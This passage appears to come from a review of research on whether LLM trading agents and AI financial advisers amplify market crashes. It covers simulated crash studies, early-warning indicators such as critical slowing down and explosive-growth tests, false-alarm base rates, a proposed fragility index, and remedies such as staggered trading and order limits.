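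The definition doesn't require the price to recover, so it can include a justified response to news. An event that meets the definition also isn't proof that machines were reacting to each other, since one large order that uses up several levels of the order book can produce a similar sequence of ticks.

### What LLM agents add to a crash

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* divides a market crisis into four phases and rates 15 published designs for LLM trading agents on each. The ratings cover whether an agent can recognise a crash early, react without waiting for the LLM, limit its losses and recover afterwards. Twelve designs received no credit in at least one phase. The ratings assess the safeguards in each design, not how a market full of such agents would behave.

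The study simulates an hour of trading in an asset with a fundamental value of $100. Its main measure is the deepest drawdown, the furthest the price falls below that value. "Value traders" buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below the fundamental value. In the test modelled on the 2010 flash crash, an outside seller sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 per second. The price should therefore fall until the value traders buy 733 shares per second, which happens at 733 / 80 = $9.17 below the fundamental value. The simulated drawdown was 9.2 per cent.

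The researchers then added agents that each held 300 shares and decided every 240 seconds whether to trade. They had asked three LLMs what they would do in various market conditions, and they set the agents' probabilities of buying and selling to match the answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash often sold after large falls when its position had lost money. With 400 agents that followed its answers, the drawdown grew from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent.

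Each run with agents had a matching run without them, with the same shock and the same random noise. The difference between the two measures what the agents added, which no one can observe directly in a real market. The last column below gives this difference as a share of the total fall.

| Market with an outside seller | Drawdown without agents | With 400 agents | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
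| Standard (decisions every 240 seconds) | 9.2% | 17.3% | 47% |
| Decisions every 120 seconds | 9.2% | 24.6% | 63% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 9.2% | 35.9% | 74% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 9.2% | 13.3% | 31% |
| Half as many value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% | 42% |
| Twice as many value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% | 47% |
| Agents follow three different models | 9.2% | 12.8% | 28% |

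The number of value traders greatly changed the size of the crash, but hardly changed the agents' share of it. Faster decisions raised the share a lot. Comparing only drawdowns might make the agents seem more destabilising in the market with few value traders, when the market itself was weaker.

The result also depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna didn't trade in response to price changes alone, so its agents added nothing to the fall. Even 800 agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash deepened the fall only to 11.6 per cent, because they bought during part of the dip. The DeepSeek probabilities came from nine answers per market condition. When the researchers resampled those answers, the drawdown with 400 agents mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent, so the small sample is not a serious problem for this result.

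The agents could also turn a minor shock into a crash. Without agents, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. The study defines a flash crash as a fall to at least 5 per cent below the fundamental value, and a "severe" crash as a fall to at least 10 per cent below it. The sale caused a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, and a severe crash in 98 per cent of runs with 800 agents. Neither definition sets a maximum duration or requires a recovery, so a slow decline would also count.

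Drawdown must account for changes in the fundamental value. In another test, the asset's value fell by 8 per cent, so measuring from the old value would have included a justified decline in the drawdown. The study measured from the new value and found that 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below it, depending on the model.

Two further measures show who loses money in a crash. In the test modelled on the 2010 flash crash, the 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66 per cent of their investors' shares at prices at least 5 per cent below value. Those investors ended the hour 6.9 per cent worse off than if they had held their shares.

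### Do slower agents need different time windows?

LLM agents can cause a large crash without an extreme fall in any single second, so a measure that requires a fall of 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds would miss these crashes. Even if the whole 17.3 per cent fall happened in one minute, a steady decline would amount to only 0.43 per cent every 1.5 seconds, about half the threshold.

A measure with a longer window can still miss a fall in price. In one set of tests, a false headline made the agents sell, and their orders arrived over about four minutes. A safeguard modelled on the one US exchanges use compared the price with its average over the previous five minutes. As the price fell, the average fell with it, and the safeguard didn't pause trading in any of 300 runs.

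A second rule was triggered when the price fell within 60 seconds by more than three times the standard deviation of price changes in calm conditions. Its window is short, but its baseline doesn't move with the crash. When it halted the agents' orders, the drawdown in the test modelled on 2010 returned to 9.2 per cent. It also raised false alarms, stopping trading in some calm hours.

The right window also depends on how long agents take to react to each other. During a five-minute sale, an agent that decides every 240 seconds can respond only once or twice, while one that decides every 60 seconds can respond about five times. An operator who records the price every five minutes would see only a single fall, not how it built up over these rounds. Operators should therefore sample more often than the agents decide, and an update that speeds up the agents may make an old window too long.

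Fast measures are still needed when agents are slow, because the agents' orders can reach much faster traders. The study's simulation has no equivalent of the 16 accounts that passed contracts around in 2010, so it can't show how slow agents and fast traders would interact. Measuring a market with both would require several time windows at once, from fractions of a second to many minutes.

Equal-volume buckets also adapt to changing speeds because they fill faster when trading picks up. The VPIN dispute shows that the labels inside a bucket must then also be based on volume rather than time. A platform could also count decisions instead of trades, and measure how far the price moves each time agents have made an average of one decision each. This would make populations with different decision speeds easier to compare, but with cycles of 60 to 600 seconds, the fastest agents would decide ten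 times for every decision by the slowest.

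## Do warning signs appear before a collapse?

Most of the measures so far describe a boom, a cascade or a crash that has already begun. An early-warning signal has to change while everything still looks normal. VPIN was meant to do this for flash crashes, but it peaked only after the 2010 crash had ended. Tests for critical slowing down, an idea from physics and ecology, instead use the small fluctuations of a system that seems calm.

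### Why a fragile system recovers slowly

Suppose x is the distance of a price from its usual level, and in each period

xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + noise.

The number a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one period later. If a is 0.5, a disturbance of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. As a approaches 1, disturbances take longer to fade, which is called critical slowing down. At 1 they don't fade at all, and the system has reached a tipping point, where a small push can move it into a very different state.

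Slower recovery changes the data in two ways. Successive values become more alike, because the correlation between them (the autocorrelation) equals a. The variance also rises, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have died out. If the noise has a variance of 1, the variance V of x satisfies V = a²V + 1, so V = 1 / (1 − a²).

| a | Disturbance left after 10 periods | Variance | Autocorrelation |
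|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 50 | 0.99 |

Variance alone is not enough evidence. If a stays at 0.5 but the random disturbances double in size, the variance also rises to 5.3, although the system recovers as quickly as before. Only the autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases.

Autocorrelation can also mislead, because an alarm triggered by rising autocorrelation would miss a population that overcorrects. In the simulated markets of Ross and colleagues, for example, Gemini agents would give a = 1 − 1.51 × 1.2 = −0.81 at a price effect of 1.2, so each disturbance comes back with the opposite sign. As a approaches −1, where the market becomes unstable, variance rises but autocorrelation falls.

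### Collapses that give no such signal

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) compares several routes to collapse in a simple model with two stable states, one high and one low.

| Cause of the collapse | Variance beforehand | Autocorrelation beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The system slowly loses its ability to recover | Rises | Rises |
| Random disturbances slowly become larger | Rises | No trend |
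| Disturbances are large but steady | No consistent trend | No consistent trend |
| One large shock from outside | No trend | No trend |

Even in the first row, the signal appears only if the system weakens slowly compared with the time it needs to recover. AI agents may not meet this condition. If a developer updates a model overnight and the loop gain jumps from 0.6 to 1.2, no signal appears because the population never passes through the fragile states in between.

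Guttal and colleagues also simulated a market in which some traders copy each other's optimism or pessimism. Its crashes come from interaction between traders, and an operator of AI agents would most want to foresee this kind of crash. But across 5,000 simulations, neither variance nor autocorrelation showed a consistent trend before the crash, because the random switching between moods was strong enough to tip the market at any time.

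### Did stock markets slow down before they crashed?

Guttal and colleagues looked for warning signs in daily values of the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They removed the long-term trend, calculated each indicator over a moving window of 500 days, and checked whether it rose during the year before the market's peak. Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. Other US, German and British indices gave similar results. They conclude that the markets were not approaching a tipping point, and that growing random disturbances probably set off the crashes.

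Rising variance could still be a useful warning. In 115 years of data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which it rose strongly. Nine preceded a major crash or a smaller crisis, and seven were false alarms. However, they count an alarm that began in December 1995 as a warning of the crash of March 2000. If a crisis must begin within a year of the alarm, seven of the 16 alarms were correct, based on their dates. The choice of measure also matters. The volatility of returns, the more familiar measure, didn't rise consistently before some of the same crashes.

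*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) tested six financial series before four crises. It used three indicators (autocorrelation, standard deviation and a measure that also captures nonlinear dependence) and two sample lengths, for 36 tests in total. On a naive calculation, 33 of the 36 trends were significant at the 1 per cent level, but 22 of those were downward, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

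The naive calculation fails because two successive 100-day windows share 99 days, so the indicator drifts smoothly even when nothing is changing. To correct for this, Diks and colleagues shuffled the daily returns to create 1,000 artificial price histories and counted how often they produced an equally strong trend. Only two of the 36 results then had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. One of the two disappeared when they fixed a flaw in how the nonlinear measure sorts data into bins.

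The result that remained statistically significant was rising autocorrelation before Black Monday in 1987. Its p-value was 0.045 on 200 days of data but 0.838 on 500 days. Someone who tried both lengths and reported only the 200-day result would have claimed to find a warning signal.

Markets may be a poor place to look for warning signs because share prices behave almost like a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last and no force pulls the price back. Their autocorrelation is therefore close to 1 even in good times, which leaves little room for it to rise before a crash. Diks and colleagues add that traders, unlike lakes or ice sheets, may respond to a warning and make the crash come sooner. AI agents that can read a public warning could do the same.

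The signal has worked better in climate records and laboratory populations, but it isn't reliable there either. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signal failed to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies.

### Slowing down in a community of LLM agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for critical slowing down among GPT-4o agents in a simulated town. Each day, the agents choose a factory to work in and share its output. They can also give each other resources or attack each other. Each agent must consume about one unit a day or leave the population. The researchers used many runs to estimate how the population tends to change at each size. These estimates gave a stable population size and a lower threshold below which the population tends to keep shrinking.

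Prompts then removed one value, such as benevolence, from about half of the agents. The second column below gives the distance between the stable level and the threshold.

| Value removed | Distance to threshold (agents) | Autocorrelation of population size |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

Communities closer to the threshold had higher autocorrelation, as the theory predicts. This doesn't show that autocorrelation can forecast a collapse, because Zhang and colleagues measured it only in runs that did not collapse, and they compared different communities instead of following one as it approached collapse. The communities also started with different numbers of agents, from 3 to 33. Autocorrelation rises when a population climbs steadily towards its stable level, so part of the difference may reflect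 how fast the communities grew.

The differences are also too small for an operator to notice quickly. The standard error of an autocorrelation a measured over n periods is approximately √[(1 − a²) / n], so the gap between 0.985 and 0.989 equals two standard errors only when n reaches about 7,400 days. Zhang and colleagues could pool 5,320 pairs of days per condition, but the operator of a single live community would have to wait for the days to pass.

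It is hard to find published studies that define a warning signal in advance and then monitor it in a population of AI agents, simulated or live, until the population collapses. The mixed LLM markets of Saxena and colleagues would suit such a test because some of their bubbles formed only after 25 fairly calm periods. But an autocorrelation of 0.5 measured over 25 periods has a standard error of about 0.17, so only a large change in autocorrelation would be detectable.

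### Testing for explosive growth

Other detectors look for a boom that feeds on itself, on the assumption that a crash will follow. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, use a regression of each price change on the previous price:

pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = α + β × pₜ₋₁ + noise

If β is zero, the price follows a random walk. If β is negative, the price tends to return to an average level, and if it is positive, growth is explosive, because a higher price leads to a larger rise. Economists call a test of whether β is zero a unit-root test, since β = 0 means that the coefficient on the previous price is exactly 1. The test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error.

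An old crash in the data can hide a new boom, because a series that rose and then fell looks as if it tends to return to its average. Phillips and colleagues therefore repeat the regression for every possible starting date, always ending with the latest observation, and keep the largest statistic. They raise an alarm if this statistic exceeds the threshold that a random walk would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. In one simulated market with several bubbles, an older test with a fixed starting date gave 0.71, too low for an alarm even at the 10 per cent level. The new test gave 8.59, far above the 1 per cent threshold of 2.71.

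They applied it to 140 years of monthly data on US share prices relative to dividends. The table lists some of the resulting alarms alongside those from rising variance in the Dow.

| Episode | Alarm from explosive growth | Alarm from rising variance | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1920s | November 1928 | June 1926, February 1929 | October 1929 |
| Mid-1950s | September 1954 | November 1954 | None |
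| 1980s | March 1986 | November 1986 | October 1987 |
| Dot-com boom | July 1995 | December 1995 | March 2000 |
| Financial crisis | October 2008 | February 2008 | September 2008 |

Both detectors raised an alarm in the mid-1950s. Phillips and colleagues count their alarm as a success because there was a boom, while Guttal and colleagues count theirs as false because no crisis followed. A detector's record therefore depends on whether it is supposed to find booms or predict crashes. In 2008, the explosive-growth test gave no warning before the collapse but responded to the collapse itself, since an accelerating fall can also look explosive.

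The alarm also goes off by chance. A 5 per cent threshold applied to about 1,640 months would produce around 80 months of alarm even if prices had followed a random walk throughout. Ignoring short episodes helps when describing history, but not when an alarm has just begun, because nobody knows yet how long it will last.

The false-alarm rate can be much higher than 5 per cent, depending on how many recent price changes the analyst includes in the full regression. When Phillips and colleagues let a common statistical procedure choose the number, the test falsely detected explosive growth in 79 per cent of simulated random walks with 400 observations. When they fixed the number at three, the rate was 4 per cent.

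Changing volatility can also make the test unreliable. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) shows that an older version, which assumes constant volatility, signals a bubble in Nvidia shares from June to November 2023. The paper's corrected test doesn't signal one then, but it does find a longer episode that lasted for much of 2024. The paper also requires the statistic to stay above its threshold for two months, which removes some false alarms but delays every true one by two months. No test of the price alone can establish whether the 2023 alarm was false, because that depends on what Nvidia was worth.

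In real markets, the main limit of tests for explosive growth is that a price may grow explosively because the asset's value does. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019), a study of European carbon permits, therefore treats explosive growth as a sign of speculation only if the factors that should determine the price aren't also growing explosively.

This objection doesn't apply in a laboratory market with a constant fundamental value, but there may be too little data for the test. Phillips and colleagues used at least 12 observations in their smallest simulations. The bubbles of o3-mini and two other models peaked about seven periods after they began. If such a bubble starts in the first few periods, it peaks before the test can produce its first result.

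### A formula that dates the crash

Sornette's log-periodic power law model goes further and estimates when a boom will end. It describes the price as

ln pₜ = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m × cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ),

where t_c is the critical time, at which a crash is most likely. With B negative and m between 0 and 1, the first two terms describe growth that keeps accelerating. Take A = 5, B = −0.1 and m = 0.5, and leave out the last term. The price is about 55 a hundred days before the critical time, 90 at 25 days, 122 at four days and 148 at the end. Its average growth rate rises from 0.7 per cent a day to 5 per cent.

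The last term adds waves that become shorter as the critical time approaches. If ω is 9.06, each wave is half as long as the one before, with peaks 80, 40, 20 and 10 days before t_c. The idea is that traders who imitate each other produce both the acceleration and the waves, and that neither can continue past t_c.

Unlike the other detectors, the model gives a date for the collapse, but it has seven adjustable numbers (A, B, C, m, ω, φ and t_c), so it can closely fit many rising curves. Several values of t_c, the collapse date, may fit almost equally well, so the estimate can move each time a new price is added. For a bubble that peaks after seven periods, there are as many unknowns as prices, so a good fit would be almost no evidence that the model is right.

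Fits to past crashes are weak evidence for the model, because the analyst already knows which booms ended in crashes and where to cut off the data. A fair test would use only forecasts published in advance, including those for booms that faded without a crash.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a platform collapses on one day in 250, and a detector catches 90 per cent of collapses but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of quiet days. Over 2,500 days, the detector would catch nine of the 10 collapses and raise false alarms on about 125 of the 2,490 quiet days. Only 9 of its 134 alarms, or about 7 per cent, would be correct.

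| False alarms on quiet days | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 0.36% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 78% |

Catching a larger share of collapses barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent, a detector that caught every collapse would still be right in only 7.4 per cent of its alarms.

Laboratory results can hide this problem. Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 mixed LLM markets. If the same detector caught 90 per cent of those runs and raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others, 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. On the platform, 7 per cent would be right, because collapses are rarer there. Studies should therefore report the rates of missed collapses and false alarms separately, so that operators can work out what share of alarms would be right at their own base rate.

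A detector whose alarms are right 7 per cent of the time can still be useful if the response causes little disruption. If a short pause always prevents the collapse, pausing at every alarm is worthwhile when a collapse does more than about 15 times as much harm as a pause. The same detector might be useless if the response is more disruptive, such as shutting the platform down for a day.

### Lead time, and settings fixed in advance

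Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the collapse. It has to be long enough to decide on a response and carry it out. Calculating a warning indicator over a moving window delays the alarm and so shortens the lead time. If the variance of a price suddenly quadruples, a window of 100 periods shows a rise of only about 30 per cent after ten periods, because 90 of its observations are still from before the change. A shorter window reacts sooner, but its estimates are noisier and produce more false alarms.

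An alarm can also come too early. Guttal and colleagues matched alarms from rising variance with crises that came between two months and more than four years after the alarms began. An operator who restricted a platform in response to an alarm like the one in 1995 would probably have lifted the restrictions long before the crash.

For AI agents, the number of decisions before the collapse may matter more than the number of days. Agents that act every second produce 500 observations in just over eight minutes, while agents that act every ten minutes take about three and a half days to produce as many.

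Analysts have to fix the window, the threshold and the period in which a collapse counts as a hit before they look at the outcome. If an analyst tries 20 independent settings on data with no signal, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Real settings overlap, so the figure would be lower, but in the 1987 result one choice made the difference between p-values of 0.045 and 0.838.

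Warning signs are easier to test on simulated agents than on stock market history, because experimenters can always produce more runs. They could choose an alarm's settings on one set of runs and test them on another, keeping the base rate of collapses as realistic as possible. They would also need runs in which the agents can see the alarm, since a threshold that works when hidden from the agents may fail once they react to it.

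## Can a measure taken in calm times forecast the damage?

It may be possible to estimate how much worse a population of agents would make a crash, even if nobody can predict when the crash will start. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes shocks, which are difficult to predict, from vulnerabilities, the features of the financial system that would amplify a shock. Supervisors can monitor vulnerabilities as they build up or recede.

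Duarte and Eisenbach (2013), in *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, measured such vulnerabilities with data on large US banks. They applied the same hypothetical loss to the banks in each quarter from 1999 onwards and calculated how much forced sales would add to it. This added loss rose quickly from 2004 and had tripled by 2008. However, the estimates were made after the crisis, too late to serve as a warning.

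*LRISK* (Jourde, Saillard and Van Dijk, 2026) estimates how far US bond funds would push down prices if investors suddenly withdrew their money. For each standard deviation of predicted pressure in January 2020, bonds fell a further 0.8 to 3.5 percentage points that February and March, depending on the statistical controls. The measure was much less useful for predicting when the whole market would come under stress. It raised the explained share of later changes in two stress indicators by at most 3.7 percentage points, and at some horizons it didn't help.

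Comparable data on AI agents don't exist yet, so *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI advisers manage people's savings. It tests whether an index measured in one period forecasts the damage the advisers do in the next.

### A market with AI advisers

Such advisers have begun to appear. The US brokerage Robinhood (2026) reported in September that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts since May to trade through their own AI agents. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes the company's own agents, for which customers can choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model. Kohli considers what would happen if AI advisers managed 1 to 15 per cent of the stock market.

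The simulated market has 20 stocks. Their underlying returns come from random blocks of real returns on 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. The blocks last 20 days on average, so calm and turbulent spells stay partly intact. The agents' orders then push prices away from the path these returns alone would produce.

The agents' orders are correlated for three reasons:

- They share data and risk models, so they all estimate volatility from the same prices in the same way.
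- They share AI models. The providers' market shares match worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent.
- They share automatic rules, which make them sell at the same time.

Half of the agents have a volatility target. For example, a client who normally keeps 60 per cent of their savings in stocks has a target of 12 per cent a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 24 per cent, the agent sells half of the stocks. Thirty per cent of agents sell half of a client's stocks after the portfolio falls more than 15 per cent from its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves, which prompts further trades.

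Kohli's main measure of damage is the 1st percentile of the five-day price moves caused by the agents, averaged over all stocks. When agents manage 5 per cent of the market, they push it down by at least 141 basis points (1.41 per cent) in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. Without agents the measure is zero, however far the market falls. Nobody could observe it directly outside a simulation.

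### The fragility index, term by term

The index uses quantities that a supervisor could in principle obtain:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Y | strength of price impact | 1 |
| σ | daily volatility of the market | 1.2% |
| s | standard deviation of the agents' combined daily orders, as a share of daily trading volume | 4% |
| κ | loop gain | 0.2 |

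In the example, the index is 10,000 × 1 × 0.012 × √0.04 / 0.8 = 30. Doubling volatility would double the index, but doubling the variability of orders would raise it by only 41 per cent, because the formula takes the square root of that variability.

The square root comes from research on large orders. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) uses eight years of complete account records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It finds that an order's effect on the price grows with its size to the power of 0.489 on average, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias. An order four times as large therefore moves the price about twice as far. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) finds that the market reacts mainly to the net total of simultaneous large orders. This supports using the agents' net orders, meaning purchases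 minus sales.

The law is less certain to hold in a crash. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) notes that the law describes fairly small orders under normal conditions, and that data outside those conditions are scarce. The paper also gives a Y of about 0.5 for US stocks, whereas Kohli's baseline uses 1. Setting Y to 0.5 in the simulation roughly halves the tail loss.

The loop gain is again the agents' effect on the price multiplied by their response to it. Kohli estimates the effect from the agents' orders and the same day's return, and the response from their orders and the previous day's return.

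### Forecasts for 240 simulated economies

Kohli created 240 economies with randomly chosen settings, including the agents' share of the market, the number of providers, the selling rules and the strength of price impact. Each ran for five years. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to forecast the tail loss in the second half. The relationship between the two was fitted on 160 economies and tested on the other 80.

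The table gives each measure's hold-out R², the share of the variation in logarithmic tail losses it explained across those 80 economies. A negative value means the forecast did worse than assuming the average for every economy.

| Measure from the first half | Hold-out R² | Average error (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 | 39 |
| Fragility index without loop gain | 0.56 | 39 |
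| Variability of the agents' combined orders | 0.35 | 49 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 | 51 |
| Correlation between agents' views | 0.12 | 55 |
| Correlation between agents' orders | 0.01 | 60 |
| Concentration of model providers | −0.01 | 59 |

The index did clearly better than the alternatives, but its errors were still large compared with the median tail loss of 87 basis points. It might help a supervisor rank markets by fragility, but it would give only a rough estimate of the damage.

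Correlation between orders forecast losses poorly, partly because it doesn't measure the orders' size. Agents that always trade together but manage 0.5 per cent of the market can do less harm than loosely correlated agents that manage 15 per cent. The effective number of agents has the same flaw. Correlation between views even had the wrong sign, since economies with more similar views tended to have smaller tail losses.

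The test doesn't quite answer whether a measure taken in calm times can forecast damage, because the index used orders from the first half of each run, including any placed during crashes. A stricter test would use only orders from calm days. Each economy also kept the same settings throughout, so the results show that the index can distinguish fragile economies from robust ones, but not that it would detect a single economy becoming more fragile.

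### Why the loop gain added nothing

In theory, the loop gain determines whether a fall in prices keeps growing, so it is surprising that removing it left the R² at 0.56. Kohli explains that the gain was small in these economies. Under the square-root law, each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, so cascades tend to limit themselves. The simulation also caps the agents' orders at one day's volume per stock and stops them from pushing the market's fall beyond 7 per cent in a day.

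Even in a harsher test with linear price impact and every agent following the selling rules, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, which raises the index by about 6 per cent. Yet the tail loss rose from 308 to 1,052 basis points as the agents' share of the market grew from 5 to 20 per cent.

The estimate may also miss some of the feedback because it averages the agents' response over all days, although many of their rules apply only under stress, and because it includes only their response to the previous day's return. Also, if agents sell because their earlier sales lowered the price, their orders become more variable, so s already includes part of the feedback's effect.

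The result shows only that this estimate of loop gain added nothing in markets that were mostly far from runaway dynamics, so loop gain may still be important. A small change to the simulation could bring the markets closer to those dynamics. In one variation, agents' orders moved prices more in turbulent markets, as happens when other traders withdraw their offers. The simulated markets survived when this effect was capped at a factor of two, but with a cap of three, one of three economies collapsed as the agents' push on prices grew without limit. The 240 economies did not include this variation, so the forecasting test provides little evidence about the situation in which loop gain should matter most.

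### Why volatility hardly changes

Tail losses grew with the agents' share of the market, but volatility barely moved.

| Agents' share of the market | Annual volatility | Tail loss (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 0 |
| 5% | 19.5% | 141 |
| 15% | 19.7% | 216 |

Volatility rises only slightly partly because independent movements add in variance, not in volatility. If a market's volatility is 19.5 per cent and agents add independent movements with a volatility of 2.8 per cent, the total is √(19.5² + 2.8²) = 19.7 per cent. The volatility figures come from a single ten-year run for each share of agents, so even the small rise may be due to chance. Excess kurtosis didn't help detect the agents either, falling from 8.5 without agents to 7.6 at the highest share.

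Another problem is that Kohli's index is proportional to volatility. Duarte and Eisenbach note that volatility is usually low just before a crisis, which makes measures based on market prices look reassuring. If volatility fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent a day, the index would halve, even if the agents' orders and rules stayed the same. A supervisor could avoid this by also calculating the index with the volatility of a past crisis, though Kohli doesn't test that version.

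### Shared rules and shared models

The AI models made the agents' views very similar. Kohli calculates an upper limit on the effective number of agents, however many clients they serve:

limit = 1 / {(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H]}

H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, 0.66 for chatbot use. The fraction of model-based variation common to all providers, ρ, is 0.48, an estimate based on *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. The fraction of variation specific to each client, h, is 0.4. These values give a limit of 2.0, and dividing the market among a very large number of providers would raise it only to 3.5. But Kohli lists no source for h. If h were 0.8, the limit with today's providers would be about 6.

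Despite this similarity, tail losses did not rise with provider concentration. Agents that prefer one stock usually sell another to buy it, which can distort both prices without moving the market as a whole, but the selling rules make agents reduce all their holdings at once. Kohli compared the AI agents with a conventional automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents' tail losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the conventional adviser's.

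Under the square-root law, shared views can soften a market-wide fall. Suppose agents with shared views have bought 9 units of stock A and sold 9 of stock B, which moves the prices by +3 and −3. Selling rules then make them sell 7 units of each stock. Net purchases are now +2 and −16, so the price effects are +1.4 and −4, an average of −1.3. Without the earlier trades, the effect on each price would be −√7, or about −2.6. With linear impact, this softening should disappear. It did weaken in the simulation, but the estimates for the two impact laws are too imprecise to tell apart.

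Provider concentration matters much more when a model fails. Kohli gave some agents a false, pessimistic signal for five days and compared each market with an identical one without the signal.

| Agents that receive the signal | Share of agents | Largest extra fall (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 100% | 122 |
| Customers of the largest chatbot provider | 80% | 105 |
| Customers of the largest provider to businesses | 40% | 67 |
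| Customers of one of ten equal providers | 10% | 19 |

This partly reconciles Kohli with *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, which argues that a fault in a shared model affects every agent at once and cannot be diversified away. Using more providers limits the damage from one faulty model but does little to reduce selling that the models didn't cause.

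However, Kohli assumes that agents' selling rules don't depend on their provider. Those agents are simple programs, whereas real LLM agents may get their selling habits from the model, as the contrast between DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Luna in the earlier crash simulations suggests. If most advisers ran on one model that sells after prices fall, provider concentration would itself synchronise the selling.

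### Replaying past crises

Kohli also replayed real returns from seven periods of stress and added agents managing 10 per cent of the market.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change in total fall due to agents (basis points) | Largest push down by agents (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the LTCM hedge fund | 25.3% | +253 | 561 |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | +109 | 351 |
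| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | −148 | 604 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | +178 | 343 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | +88 | 312 |
| 2020, Covid-19 | 39.7% | +858 | 939 |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | −15 | 213 |

The agents deepened the sudden crash of 2020 by almost nine percentage points but made the 2008 low slightly less severe. The 2008 decline was slow enough for the agents to sell early and begin buying back before the market reached its low. They still pushed prices down by as much as 6 per cent during the decline. The changes for 2018 and 2022 are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

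The same agents therefore caused very different damage depending on the speed of the crash. An index based only on their behaviour beforehand could not have predicted this difference. A forecast of damage needs to specify the shock, as Duarte and Eisenbach do for banks.

The replays treat the historical returns as independent of automatic selling. But real investors also sold under similar rules in these crises, so the historical falls already include some of the amplification that the agents repeat. The 858 basis points are best used to compare types of crash, not to estimate what AI advisers would have done in 2020.

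### Which remedies reduced the damage?

Kohli tested each remedy on runs with the same underlying returns, clients and views as the baseline. Client welfare is the annual return minus trading costs and a penalty for risk.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Change in client welfare (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% | +3 |
| Views that depend more on the client (h = 0.8) | +6% | +41 |
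| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | −226 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +40 |
| Different rule settings for different agents | −52% | −2 |
| Limit on the agents' combined orders | −35% | 0 |
| Last three remedies together | −63% | +36 |

Making views more diverse didn't reduce market-wide losses, and random noise was costly because it made agents trade far more. Stopping the agents from selling at the same time helped much more. The limit on orders applied once they reached 20 per cent of daily volume. On its own, this limit restricted trading on 14.6 per cent of days, but on only 0.7 per cent when combined with the other two remedies.

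The best remedy depended on the selling rule. For volatility targets, varying the settings reduced tail losses by 65 per cent, while slower trading reduced them by 19 per cent. For rules triggered by a client's losses, slower trading reduced tail losses by 34 per cent, while varying the settings had no clear effect. A volatility target responds mainly to turbulence across the whole market, which slower trading can't remove. A loss rule sells half a portfolio at once, so spreading out the sale helps more.

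The three remedies together cut tail losses by 59 to 70 per cent under all 14 alternative assumptions. Their effect on clients was much less certain. Estimates ranged from −103 to +273 basis points a year, and none was distinguishable from zero. Kohli reports no measurable cost to clients, but a moderate cost remains possible.

### Measuring the agents without seeing individual trades

The index requires the combined orders of agents on competing platforms, which no firm can see alone. Kohli shows that the platforms would only need to share totals. For the effective number of agents, each platform divides every client's net trade by its usual size and adds up the results. If S is the total over N clients, then

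effective number = N² / average of S².

For 1,000 clients with a correlation of 0.3, S² averages 300,700. The effective number is therefore 1,000,000 / 300,700 = 3.3, which matches the value calculated from the correlation.

A cryptographic method called secure aggregation would let the platforms combine their totals without revealing them to each other or to the supervisor. Adding random noise to the combined total would make it hard to tell whether any particular client was included, a protection called differential privacy. When many clients trade alike, the noise is small compared with the total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting tested, the median error in the effective number was 0.2 per cent.

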